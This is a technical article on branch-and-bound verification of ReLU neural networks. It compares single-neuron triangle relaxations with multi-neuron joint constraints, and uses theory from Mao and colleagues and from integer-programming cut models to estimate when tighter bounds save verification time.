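# Multi-neuron relaxations in branch-and-bound verification of neural networks

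## How a verifier relaxes and splits a ReLU network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network can and cannot output over a range of inputs. The proof must cover every input in the range, usually infinitely many, whereas testing tries them one at a time. Typical claims are that an image classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes by no more than some small amount, or that a network advising pilots on collision avoidance never gives certain advice in a certain kind of encounter.

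The leading verifiers use branch-and-bound, an old method from optimisation. They compute a quick, pessimistic bound on the network's worst output. If the bound is too pessimistic to give an answer, they split the problem into smaller ones, where the same method is more accurate, and repeat the process on each. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this as the state-of-the-art approach and lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the tools that use it.

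A verifier can also tighten the bound itself, for example with a multi-neuron relaxation, which adds constraints that link several neurons. Each bound then takes longer to compute, and splitting alone would eventually have closed the gap. Whether the tighter bound is worth the extra time depends on how many subproblems it saves and how fast the looser bound was to compute.

### The verification problem

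A feedforward network alternates affine layers and activation layers. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. An activation layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Each such unit is a neuron, with input $z$ and output $y$.

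Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, pose verification as a minimisation:

$$\min_{x \in C} f(x), \qquad C = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The point $x_0$ is a given input, such as an image, and $C$ is the box of all inputs that differ from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate. The output $f(x)$ is a single number, and the property holds if $f(x) > 0$ everywhere in $C$. For a classifier, $f$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, and one more affine layer can compute this difference. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" to this form by adding layers that take maxima.

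A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every property. The problem is NP-hard, so complete verifiers can take exponential time in the worst case. An incomplete verifier instead computes a lower bound on the minimum of $f$ over $C$. If the bound is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. To refute a property, a verifier needs a counterexample, which is an input in $C$ at which $f$ is not positive.

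### The triangle relaxation

Only the ReLUs make the problem hard. Without them $f$ would be linear, and minimising a linear function over a box takes a few lines of arithmetic. A verifier first computes a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$, called intermediate bounds, on the input $z$ of each ReLU. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron passes its input through unchanged over the whole region, and if $u \le 0$, it always outputs 0. Such neurons are stable, and the verifier can replace them with linear functions without any error. A neuron is unstable if its input can take either sign. In practice, verifiers treat a neuron as unstable whenever $l < 0 < u$, so loose bounds lead them to treat some neurons as unstable that tighter bounds would show to be stable.

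An exact encoding exists. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, write the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which one yes-or-no variable per unstable neuron records whether that neuron is active. Letting this variable take any value between 0 and 1, and then eliminating it, leaves three inequalities for each unstable neuron:

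$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

They enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. This is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$, so it is the tightest convex relaxation in terms of a neuron's own input and output. The error is largest at $z = 0$, where the triangle has height $-ul/(u-l)$. This height is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1, and falls to about 0.09 when the lower bound is −0.1. Every relaxation depends on the intermediate bounds in this way, and much of the work in a good verifier goes into computing them.

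The triangle relaxation fails even on a very small network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that both receive $x$, and output $y_1 - y_2$. The network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is 0 for every input. Both neurons are unstable, and the upper side of each triangle is $y \le (x+1)/2$. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this same triangle to illustrate the relaxation. At $x = 0$ the triangles allow $y_1$ and $y_2$ to take any values between 0 and 0.5 independently, so the relaxed output ranges over $[-0.5, 0.5]$. A verifier using this relaxation therefore cannot prove that the output stays above −0.1, although this is true.

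A linear programming solver, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, can find the exact minimum of $f$ over all the triangles together, but it is slow. Bunel and colleagues took more than two seconds to solve a single linear program for a convolutional handwritten-digit network with 4,804 activation units, and a branch-and-bound search may need many thousands of bounds.

### Bound propagation

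Bound propagation reaches similar bounds without a solver. CROWN is the best-known version, and its extension beta-CROWN is the baseline in most later comparisons.

The verifier works backwards from the output. At the last hidden layer, $f$ is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs $y$ plus a constant. To bound $f$ from below, the verifier replaces each unstable neuron's $y$ with a linear function of its $z$, chosen according to the sign of the weight. Where the weight is negative, a large $y$ lowers $f$, so the verifier uses the upper side of the triangle. Where the weight is positive, it needs a lower bound on $y$ and uses a line through the origin, $\alpha z$. Any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. The triangle's two lower sides have slopes 0 and 1, but a backward pass can use only one line per neuron.

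The result is a lower bound on $f$ that is linear in the $z$ of that layer. Each $z$ is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so substituting it gives a weighted sum of those outputs, and the verifier can repeat the replacement one layer further back. After the substitution at the first layer, the bound is an expression $a^\top x + c$ that depends only on the input. Its minimum over the box has the closed form $a^\top x_0 - \varepsilon \|a\|_1 + c$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The verifier obtains the intermediate bounds by running the same procedure with each hidden neuron as the output.

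The slopes matter a good deal. In the two-neuron network $y_1$ has weight +1 and $y_2$ has weight −1, which gives

$$f(x) \;\ge\; \alpha x - \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 1) \;=\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)x - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The minimum over $[-1, 1]$ is $-\tfrac12 - |\alpha - \tfrac12|$. It rises from −1 at a slope of 0 or 1 to −0.5 at a slope of one half, which is the best bound the triangle relaxation can give. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) search for good slopes by gradient ascent. They differentiate the bound with respect to every $\alpha$, take a step uphill, and clip the slopes back into $[0, 1]$. They report that this can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program, because the steps are matrix arithmetic that suits graphics processors (GPUs).

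The method can give a better bound than the linear program. A solver has to hold $l$ and $u$ fixed, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In bound propagation, $l$ and $u$ also depend on slopes, so gradient ascent can tighten them together with the final bound.

### The branch-and-bound loop

When the bound comes out negative and no counterexample has turned up, the verifier starts to split. Bunel and colleagues give a general form of the loop, which for a yes-or-no question simplifies to this:

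1. Take an undecided subproblem from the list, usually the one with the lowest bound. At the start the list holds only the original problem.
2. Split it into two subproblems that together cover it.
3. Compute a lower bound for each half. Discard a half if its bound is positive, and put it on the list otherwise.
4. Evaluate the network at some inputs from each half. If one of them gives a negative output, stop: the property is false.
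5. If the list is empty, stop: the property is true. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Step 2 can split either the input or a neuron. An input split cuts the box in half along one coordinate. It tightens the limits of neurons in every layer and never produces an empty subproblem, and Bunel and colleagues found it highly effective for small networks with few inputs. It is a poor choice for a 784-pixel image because each cut narrows only one coordinate. A neuron split divides the problem by the sign of one unstable neuron's input $z$. The neuron is linear in each half, with $y = z$ where $z \ge 0$ and $y = 0$ where $z < 0$. Verifiers for image networks mostly split neurons.

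Splitting on neurons makes branch and bound complete. Once every unstable neuron in a subproblem has a fixed sign, the network is linear there, and minimising its output under those sign conditions is a linear program, which can be solved exactly. With $n$ unstable neurons there are at most $2^n$ sign patterns, so the search must end. In practice, the search is only useful if it discards subproblems long before all their neurons have fixed signs.

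The argument assumes that the bound accounts for the sign conditions, but plain bound propagation ignores them. It replaces a split neuron with the right linear function but minimises over the whole box, including inputs that violate the condition. Xu and colleagues prove that branch-and-bound with such a bound is incomplete. In the two-neuron network, for example, suppose the search has made the first neuron active and the second inactive. Then $f(x) = x$, whose minimum over the box is −1. The conditions $x \ge 0$ and $x < 0$ contradict each other, so the subproblem contains no inputs, but the verifier has a negative bound and no neuron left to split. Xu and colleagues solve this by calling a linear-programming solver whenever it happens.

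### The multiplier for a split

Wang and colleagues removed the need for the solver. Their method attaches a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ to each split neuron. When the backward pass reaches that neuron's layer, it adds $-\beta z$ to the expression if the split requires $z \ge 0$, and $+\beta z$ if it requires $z < 0$. The added term is zero or negative wherever the split condition holds, so the expression remains a valid lower bound on the subproblem. Outside the subproblem the term is positive, which raises the expression there and so raises its minimum over the box.

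For the contradictory case above, the expression becomes $x - \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x$. Setting $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$ makes it 0 everywhere, which is enough to show that the output stays above −0.1. When two conditions contradict each other by some margin, the bound can grow without limit. For instance, with $x \ge 0.5$ and $x \le -0.5$, setting both multipliers to $\beta$ cancels the terms in $x$ and leaves $+\beta$, which can be arbitrarily large. The verifier can then conclude that the subproblem is empty.

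The full bound is a function $g(\alpha, \beta)$, and beta-CROWN maximises it by gradient ascent on both sets of parameters, clipping each $\alpha$ to $[0, 1]$ and each $\beta$ to be non-negative. Any values in those ranges give a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, with intermediate bounds held fixed and the parameters at their best values, $g$ equals the optimum of the linear program with the split conditions included. Beta-CROWN is therefore complete when all unstable neurons are split. A pass takes about as much computation as in CROWN, and a GPU can process many subproblems in one batch.

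### Refreshing the intermediate bounds

Splitting one neuron also gives information about others, and verifiers differ in how much of it they use. If the verifier splits the first neuron of the small network but keeps the old limits of −1 and 1 for the second, the second triangle is unchanged and the lower bound stays at −0.5 in both halves, even with the best multipliers. If it instead recomputes the second neuron's limits after the split, they become 0 and 1 in the half with $x \ge 0$, and −1 and 0 in the other half. The second neuron is then stable in both halves and the output is exactly 0, so this one split solves the problem.

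Even a verifier that refreshes its bounds may miss this case, because the two neurons are in the same layer and beta-CROWN uses only the splits in earlier layers when it bounds a hidden neuron. Splitting the input at 0 avoids this problem because it directly gives both neurons a smaller range.

Bunel and colleagues used a five-input network for aircraft collision avoidance to measure the benefit of recomputing bounds after each split. Their variant reluBaB uses the same triangles and the same kind of split as the older verifier Planet, but recomputes all bounds at every subproblem with a linear-programming solver. It did significantly better, though part of the gap may come from its potentially faster solver. Recomputing all bounds this way is impractical for larger networks, because each unstable neuron needs two bounds and a medium-sized convolutional network needs thousands per subproblem.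 *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) instead computes intermediate bounds once, before the first split. The bounds are looser, but the verifier visits more subproblems in the same time, which improved overall performance in the experiments.

The same paper gives a simple rule for choosing how many optimisation steps to run for each bound. Splits improve the bound less as the search goes deeper, so at some depth the time is better spent on tightening each bound. The verifier keeps a running average of how much recent splits have raised the bound. It switches to more steps when their expected gain, discounted for the extra running time, exceeds that average. Joint constraints involve the same trade-off but require more computation.

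### Choosing which neuron to split

A bad choice of neuron can double the number of subproblems without improving the bounds. Ideally, the verifier would try splitting each unstable neuron, bound both halves, and keep the best split, but this is far too slow with thousands of candidates. Verifiers instead choose neurons using branching scores, which take much less computation.

BaBSR, the score that Bunel and colleagues introduced, estimates from one backward pass how much the bound would change if a given neuron became linear. It ignores the effects on earlier layers. For a neuron with bias $b$ and limits $l$ and $u$, the score is

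$$s = \left| \min\!\left( \tfrac{u}{u-l}\,\nu b,\; \left(\tfrac{u}{u-l} - 1\right)\nu b \right) - \tfrac{ul}{u-l}\,\max(\nu, 0) \right|,$$

where $\nu$ is the neuron's weight in the backward expression with its sign reversed. The last term is the height of the triangle at $z = 0$, which counts only if the bound uses the upper side. In the two-neuron network the biases are zero, and the scores are 0 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second. This is the right order. Splitting the second neuron raises the lower bound to 0 in both halves even with the old limits, while splitting the first, as above, leaves it at −0.5.

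Filtered smart branching (FSB), from *Improved Branch and Bound*, adds a step that tests a shortlist of splits before choosing one. From each layer, it shortlists the neuron with the highest modified BaBSR score and the neuron with the largest triangle term. The modified score favours splits that help both halves over splits that help only one. FSB then computes a quick bound for both halves of each candidate split and picks the candidate whose worse half has the highest bound. The extra computation grows with the number of layers, not the number of neurons. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), FSB is still the best heuristic available in α,β-CROWN.

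### Joint constraints

Each triangle in the two-neuron network is as tight as it can be. The error arises because the relaxation does not encode that both neurons receive the same input. Adding the linear constraint $y_1 = y_2$, which holds for every real input, removes all the points at which the triangles let the outputs differ. The relaxed output is then exactly 0, without a split. A constraint that relates several neurons to one another is called a joint constraint.

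A joint constraint on a single pair saves one split. The saving grows exponentially when a network has $n$ such pairs, each with its own input, and outputs the sum of their differences. Each unsplit pair contributes −0.5 to the lower bound, so proving that the sum stays above −0.1 requires splitting every pair along every path of the search tree. This produces $2^n$ final subproblems, about a million for 20 pairs, whereas 20 joint constraints prove the same bound without splitting. ETH SRI, the group behind the verifier MN-BaB, argues in a blog post that because the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, a bound that settles subproblems at a smaller depth can save exponentially many of them. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) adds that single splits achieve less in larger networks,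 where many more neurons are unstable. The example of duplicate pairs is extreme, because neurons in a trained network rarely duplicate each other exactly, and a joint constraint on loosely related neurons tightens the relaxation much less.

It also leaves open how a verifier finds such constraints. The tightest relaxation of a layer is the convex hull of all its input-output pairs, the smallest convex region that contains them, but computing it takes time exponential in the number of neurons. In 2019, Singh and colleagues proposed a compromise called k-ReLU, which computes the convex hull for each small group of $k$ unstable neurons and imposes the resulting constraints together. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) cites their result on a 9×200 fully connected network, where k-ReLU proved 506 regions robust, compared with 316 for the single-neuron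 verifier RefineZono.

k-ReLU solves each hull problem exactly, in $2k$ dimensions, and this limits the number and size of the groups. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, replaced the exact hull by an approximate one that takes polynomial time, which let them process up to a hundred times as many groups. PRIMA forms overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons. For each group it first encloses the possible inputs in an octahedron-like shape with $3^k - 1$ faces, which limits sums and differences of the inputs as well as each input alone. It then cuts this shape where the inputs change sign, so that every ReLU in the group is linear on every piece, and builds one convex region around the outputs of all the pieces, working up from lower-dimensional problems. The constraints from all groups go into a linear program.

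Without the limits on sums and differences, a verifier would know only that $z_1$ and $z_2$ each lie between −1 and 1. The convex hull for the pair would then just combine the two separate triangles, and treating the neurons jointly would gain nothing. In the two-neuron network, $y_1 = y_2$ follows from the upper and lower limits on $z_1 - z_2$, which are both 0. Using larger groups, and more of them, tightens the relaxation further, but Mao and colleagues proved that no convex relaxation of this kind is exact for every network. They also show that joint constraints can be made complete by splitting the input region into convex pieces or by rewriting the network as an equivalent one with extra, specially designed ReLU neurons.

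## What theory says about the splits a tighter relaxation saves

A joint constraint can replace a split, but the impossibility result of Mao and colleagues shows that, for some networks, adding more joint constraints cannot remove the need to split. They also prove that, when a verifier does split, an ideal joint relaxation never needs more subproblems in the worst case than a single-neuron one. This second result does not show that the joint relaxation needs fewer subproblems, and it does not cover running time.

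### The universal convex barrier

Mao and colleagues use the name $\mathcal{P}_1$ for the relaxation that treats each layer in turn as tightly as possible. It takes the convex hull of the first layer's input-output pairs over the input region, passes the resulting set of outputs to the next layer, and repeats this through the last layer. Practical methods such as k-ReLU and PRIMA are looser versions of $\mathcal{P}_1$, so they also fail on any network where it fails.

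Their counterexample has two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$

and the rest of the network computes $f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. The pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ that real inputs can produce fill the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two thin spikes that run along the axes from 1 to 2. Everywhere on this set $f$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 at $(1, 0)$, so the true minimum is 1.

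The tips of the spikes are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. No input produces their midpoint, $(1,1)$, but it lies in the convex hull, and $f = 0$ there. A layer-by-layer relaxation builds the constraints on each later layer to hold for every point that layer receives, including $(1,1)$, so they cannot exclude it. The relaxed minimum is therefore at most 0, and no relaxation of this kind can prove that $f$ stays above 0.5. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

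Two splits bring the lower bound to its true value of 1. The first, on the sign of the first neuron's input, raises the bound to 1 in the inactive half but only to 0.5 in the active half, because the hull there still contains the unreachable point $(1, 0.5)$. The second, on the other neuron, raises it to 1 everywhere.

An obvious remedy is to relax several layers together, so that the constraints can connect $u_1$ and $u_2$ directly to the inputs. Relaxing all $L$ layers together is exact, but it amounts to solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% together, even 99%, is not enough. They take a network on which $\mathcal{P}_1$ fails and insert layers that copy their input between its two parts. With enough of these, no group of jointly relaxed layers includes layers from both parts, and the copying layers pass on only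 the convex hull, which still contains $(1,1)$. The counterexample has five layers, counting affine and ReLU layers separately. Adding seven copying layers makes twelve, and a relaxation that treats any six consecutive layers jointly then fails just as $\mathcal{P}_1$ did.

Earlier work called the limit on single-neuron relaxations the convex barrier. Mao and colleagues call their result the universal convex barrier and extend it to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. The result is worst-case because it constructs, for each relaxation, a network on which that relaxation fails. Nobody would train such a network in practice, for example one with seven layers that do nothing. The result still rules out a complete verifier that relies on a convex relaxation alone.

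### Rewriting the network

A verifier that wants exact bounds from $\mathcal{P}_1$ must therefore change the problem, either by splitting it or by rewriting the network. For the rewriting, Mao and colleagues append a small clipping network to the output. If $m$ and $n$ are the true minimum and maximum of the output $y$, it computes

$$m + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - m) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - n),$$

which leaves every reachable output unchanged. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and $n - m$. This is a linear condition on the pair, so the convex hull preserves it, and $\mathcal{P}_1$ returns exactly $m$ and $n$ however poor its bounds were before the clipping.

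The construction requires knowing the exact answer in advance, so it is not useful as an algorithm, but it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds exactly. The triangle relaxation, by contrast, cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, an earlier result that Mao and colleagues cite.

### Partition complexity

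Mao and colleagues measure splitting by counting the leaves of the search tree, the subproblems that the search closes without splitting. Their branch-and-bound procedure computes exact bounds on the output, and it closes a subproblem only when the subproblem's bounds are guaranteed to be exact. The partition complexity of a relaxation on a given network and input region is the largest number of leaves the search can end with, across all possible orders of splitting neurons.

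With a single-neuron relaxation, the procedure is guaranteed to close a subproblem only when every neuron in it is stable. With $\mathcal{P}_1$, it can close a subproblem as soon as the input region is a convex polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) and stays one after every layer.

Proposition 5.3 justifies the rule for $\mathcal{P}_1$. It states that if convex polytopes $H_1, \dots, H_\nu$ together produce every output of the network, and each remains a convex polytope through all the layers, then

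$$\min f(X) = \min_k \ell(f, \mathcal{P}_1, H_k),$$

where $\ell$ is the lower bound that $\mathcal{P}_1$ computes on each piece. The same holds for the maximum. The proof follows one piece through the network. If the set entering a layer is exactly the reachable one, the relaxation returns the convex hull of that layer's reachable outputs. Those outputs already form a convex set, so the hull adds nothing, and the next layer again receives exactly the reachable set.

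Proposition 5.6 then compares the two kinds of relaxation. For every network $f$ and input polytope $X$, and for any single-neuron relaxation $\mathcal{S}$,

$$\#\mathrm{Partition}(\mathcal{P}_1, f, X) \;\le\; \#\mathrm{Partition}(\mathcal{S}, f, X).$$

To prove it, take any tree that the search with $\mathcal{P}_1$ can produce. The single-neuron search can make the same splits in the same order without closing any branch sooner, because once all neurons are stable the network is linear, every image is convex, and $\mathcal{P}_1$ would have stopped too. Where $\mathcal{P}_1$ stops, the single-neuron search continues until every neuron is stable, which can only add leaves.

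### An exponential gap

The gap can be exponential. Mao and colleagues show this with a network that computes the maximum of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. For two numbers it uses

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and for more it repeats the step, comparing the running maximum with the next number each time. There are $d - 1$ unstable neurons, and all $2^{d-1}$ combinations of their signs occur.

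For the maximum of two numbers, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the maximum cannot exceed 1. Write $c$ for the ReLU's output and $b$ for $x_2$. When $x_1 \ge x_2$, the pair $(c, b)$ ranges over the triangle $c \ge 0$, $b \ge 0$, $c + b \le 1$. When $x_1 < x_2$, it lies on one edge of that triangle. The reachable set is therefore convex, so $\mathcal{P}_1$ yields the constraint $c + b \le 1$, which gives the exact bound. The same argument works at every later step, so the partition complexity of $\mathcal{P}_1$ is 1 for every $d$. Joint constraints with one ReLU output per layer are enough for this result, so the full strength of $\mathcal{P}_1$ is unnecessary. k-ReLU would not help, because it groups only unstable neurons and reduces to the triangle relaxation when there is only one.

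In the single-neuron search, splitting the first neuron decides which of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is larger and leaves two problems, each a maximum of $d - 1$ numbers. Neither has exact bounds, so the search splits both, and ends with $2^{d-1}$ leaves. For 20 numbers, that is 524,288 leaves, compared with 1.

This count depends on the order of the splits and on whether the bounds must be exact. Suppose the search only has to prove that the maximum stays below 1.1, and it starts with the last neuron instead of the first. In one half, the network outputs $x_d$, which is at most 1, so that half needs no more splits even though $d - 2$ other neurons are still unstable. In the other half, the network outputs the maximum of the first $d - 1$ numbers, and the search repeats the step there. It finishes with $d$ leaves, or 20 for 20 numbers. Joint constraints still reduce the number of leaves, but by a factor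 of 20 instead of half a million.

### What carries over to a working verifier

Proposition 5.6 shows only that a tighter relaxation needs no more subproblems than a looser one. The two counts can be equal, as they are when the network has no unstable neurons. Both are worst cases over all branching orders, whereas a real verifier follows one order, usually chosen by a good branching score.

The proof's result depends mostly on the stopping rules. A single-neuron search must continue until every neuron is stable, so the quality of its relaxation does not affect the number of splits, and a very crude relaxation needs as many as the triangle relaxation. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which computes $|x|$, shows how strict the rules are. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives the exact output range, 0 to 1, before any split. Both rules still require a split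 because the neurons are unstable and their joint outputs form an L-shape, which is not convex.

Bunel and colleagues point out that a verifier could skip computing the bound and only check whether the relaxed output can fall below zero. A loose bound is enough in subproblems where the property holds by a wide margin, so a tighter relaxation saves no splits there.

The proposition also assumes a relaxation that nobody can compute for a network of useful size, since finding the convex hull of a layer takes exponential time. The search would also have to check whether the image of each region is convex. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that dividing regions into suitable polytopes may take a lot of computation, and they leave a practical algorithm to future work.

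Active Set (De Palma and colleagues, 2021) and MN-BaB (Ferrari and colleagues, 2022) both use joint constraints during branch-and-bound. Mao and colleagues mistakenly say that all existing methods bound their subproblems with single-neuron relaxations, and for that reason they present joint constraints inside branch-and-bound as a direction to explore. They cite the MN-BaB paper, which describes the two verifiers side by side.

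If a verifier adds joint constraints to every subproblem and solves the tighter relaxation as well as it solved the triangle relaxation, no bound falls. Any search tree that proved a property with the triangle relaxation therefore still proves it, so the smallest possible tree never grows. This holds for any joint constraints and requires no special stopping rule.

### When a tighter relaxation makes the tree larger

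A verifier builds the tree that its branching rule produces rather than searching for the smallest possible one, and extra constraints can change the rule's choices. Shah, Dey and Molinaro (2024) studied this for mixed-integer programs in general in *Non-Monotonicity of Branching Rules with respect to Linear Relaxations*. They proved that adding a single cutting plane, a constraint that tightens the relaxation without excluding any true solution, can make the tree exponentially larger.

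The proof uses full strong branching, the computationally heavy rule that practical branching scores approximate. The problem consists of $n$ independent copies of a small program with two binary variables, $x$ and $y$. Without the cut, $y$ scores 4.37 and $x$ scores 0.96, so the rule splits on $y$. One half of each split closes after one more step, so the tree is a long chain with at most $4n + 1$ nodes. The cut lowers the score of $y$ to 0.86 and raises that of $x$ to 1.31. The rule then splits on $x$ first, both halves stay open, and the tree has at least $6(2^{\lfloor n/9 \rfloor} - 1)$ nodes. With 180 copies, adding this valid and seemingly useful cut increases the tree from at most 721 nodes to more than six million.

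Such cases are extreme, so Shah and colleagues also ran experiments on random knapsack problems and on a standard library of integer programs. Cuts that closed a large part of the gap between the relaxed and true optimum usually shrank the tree a good deal, but cuts that closed only a little of it had unpredictable effects and often made the tree larger. None of these problems came from neural networks, but splitting a neuron is the same operation as fixing a yes-or-no variable. A few weak joint constraints may therefore not help a verifier, and may even harm it.

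### A cost model

Even a smaller tree can take longer to search. The running time of a branch-and-bound verifier is roughly

$$T = \frac{N \times c}{p},$$

where $N$ is the number of subproblems, $c$ is the time to bound one of them, and $p$ is the average number that the hardware processes at once. Let the subscript $s$ stand for single-neuron bounds and $j$ for bounds with joint constraints. Joint constraints save time when

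$$\frac{N_s}{N_j} \;>\; \frac{c_j}{c_s} \times \frac{p_s}{p_j}.$$

The left side is the saving in subproblems. The right side is the extra cost of each bound, multiplied by any loss of parallelism.

The following example, which does not come from a paper, reuses the sum of $m$ duplicate pairs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, each with its own input between −1 and 1. The task is to prove that the sum stays above −0.25. An unsplit pair has a lower bound of −0.5 under the relaxation, so a single one is enough to keep a subproblem open.

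If the verifier recomputes the bounds of all neurons after each split, one split settles a pair, and the tree has $2^m$ leaves and $2^{m+1} - 1$ subproblems in total.

Many verifiers refresh fewer bounds. MN-BaB, for instance, leaves the intermediate bounds unchanged up to and including the layer of the split neuron. One split per pair is then enough only if the search starts with the neuron that BaBSR prefers. If it starts with the other one, it has to split both. Two of the four resulting cases require both $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$. These cases still contain the point $x = 0$, so the search must keep them open until it has settled every other pair. The tree then has $4^m$ leaves.

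With the joint constraint $y_1 = y_2$ for each pair, the verifier proves the property in one subproblem.

The remaining quantity is the running-time ratio $c_j/c_s$. Ferrari and colleagues' timings without any splitting suggest a ratio of about 33 for one of their networks and about 6 for another. If the verifier handles one subproblem at a time, joint constraints save time once $2^{m+1} - 1$ exceeds the ratio. At a ratio of 33, this takes five pairs ($m = 5$), for which splitting needs 63 subproblems (four pairs need only 31). At a ratio of 6, it takes two pairs, for which splitting needs 7. In the bad case with $4^m$ leaves, the thresholds fall to three pairs and one pair.

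### How batching moves the break-even point

A GPU changes this calculation because it can bound many subproblems in about the time it needs for one. Suppose it can bound up to 1,024 subproblems per batch with a single-neuron relaxation, and the verifier works through the tree level by level. The first eleven levels, which grow from 1 to 1,024 subproblems, then need one batch each, and only deeper levels need more.

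| Pairs ($m$) | Subproblems with splitting | Batches of up to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 63 | 6 |
| 6 | 127 | 7 |
| 13 | 16,383 | 25 |
| 14 | 32,767 | 41 |

The joint bound is a single subproblem, so batching doesn't speed it up, and it still takes as long as 6 or 33 batches. The break-even point moves from two pairs to six at the lower ratio, and from five pairs to 14 at the higher one. On small problems the GPU has idle capacity, so extra subproblems add almost no time.

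Once the tree is large enough to fill the GPU, each further pair doubles the work of splitting. A thousandfold advantage in parallelism therefore offsets at most about ten extra pairs, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. With batching, joint constraints in this example still become worthwhile, but only at a larger number of pairs.

The example favors joint constraints because they settle every pair in it. Suppose instead that they settle only $k$ of the $m$ pairs and the search has to split the rest. Both methods then have large trees and can fill the GPU. The joint constraints remove $k$ levels of splitting, which reduces the number of subproblems by a factor close to $2^k$, however large $m$ is. If the batches are equally large, joint constraints must settle six pairs to justify a ratio of 33, and three to justify a ratio of 6. They also take up memory, and if this cuts the batch size to a quarter,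 they must settle two more pairs.

### Weaker constraints and where to add them

Integer programming researchers have studied the same trade-off in a more general form. *An Abstract Model for Branch and Cut* (Kazachkov, Le Bodic and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) describes a tree by how far it must raise the bound, how much each split or round of cuts raises it, and how much longer each node takes as cuts are added. One of its examples closely resembles the duplicate pairs. Each of the example's $m$ parts needs either one split or one cut, so branching alone takes $2^{m+1} - 1$ nodes, while $m$ cuts suffice. The example comes from *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization - II* (Basu, Conforti and colleagues, 2020), which gives general conditions under which combining cuts with branching is exponentially more efficient than using either alone.

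Kazachkov and colleagues prove that cuts of constant strength always reduce total solving time on sufficiently hard problems if the time per node grows at most polynomially with the number of cuts. This is because branching alone takes exponential time. For any given problem, though, the fastest tree has no cuts if each cut slows the nodes down enough.

Assuming that every cut improves the bound equally is optimistic. In their own tests on 12 integer programs, later rounds of cuts tended to improve the bound less than earlier ones. Jiang (2026), in *Sharp Logarithmic Thresholds for Cut Schedules in an Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model*, works out how quickly the returns can diminish before cuts lose their exponential advantage. Let $C_k$ be the total improvement from the first $k$ cuts. The outcome depends on the limit $\gamma$ of $C_k / \log k$. If $\gamma$ is infinite, cuts provide nearly all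 of the bound improvement on hard problems. If it is finite but positive, cuts and splits both contribute, and the tree grows exponentially but at a lower rate than without cuts. If $\gamma$ is 0, the growth rate is the same as without cuts, although the tree may still be smaller by a constant factor.

The middle case can still save many nodes. Suppose each split raises the bound by 1, the $k$th cut raises it by $1/k$, and the target is 20. Branching alone needs 2,097,151 nodes. The smallest tree in the model has 4,550 cuts followed by 11 levels of splits, for a total of 8,645 nodes. These figures are node counts, not running times, and every node in the branching part would have to include all 4,550 cuts.

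Han and Kazachkov (2026), in *The Strength of Root Cuts in an Extended Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model*, minimise time instead, including the time needed to generate the cuts. In one of their examples, an 11-node tree takes less time than a 10-node tree (12.2 units against 12.7) because fewer of its nodes carry a cut. They also show that if every split helps both halves equally, at least one of the fastest trees has all its cuts at the root, so that every subproblem inherits them.

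Splitting a neuron often improves the bound more in one half than in the other. In the counterexample to $\mathcal{P}_1$, the first split raised the bound to 1 on one side and 0.5 on the other. When this happens, the fastest tree may add cuts at any depth, and only in some of its branches. Han and Kazachkov prove an upper limit on the time a verifier can lose by keeping all its cuts at the root, and in their simulations the loss was much smaller than this limit.

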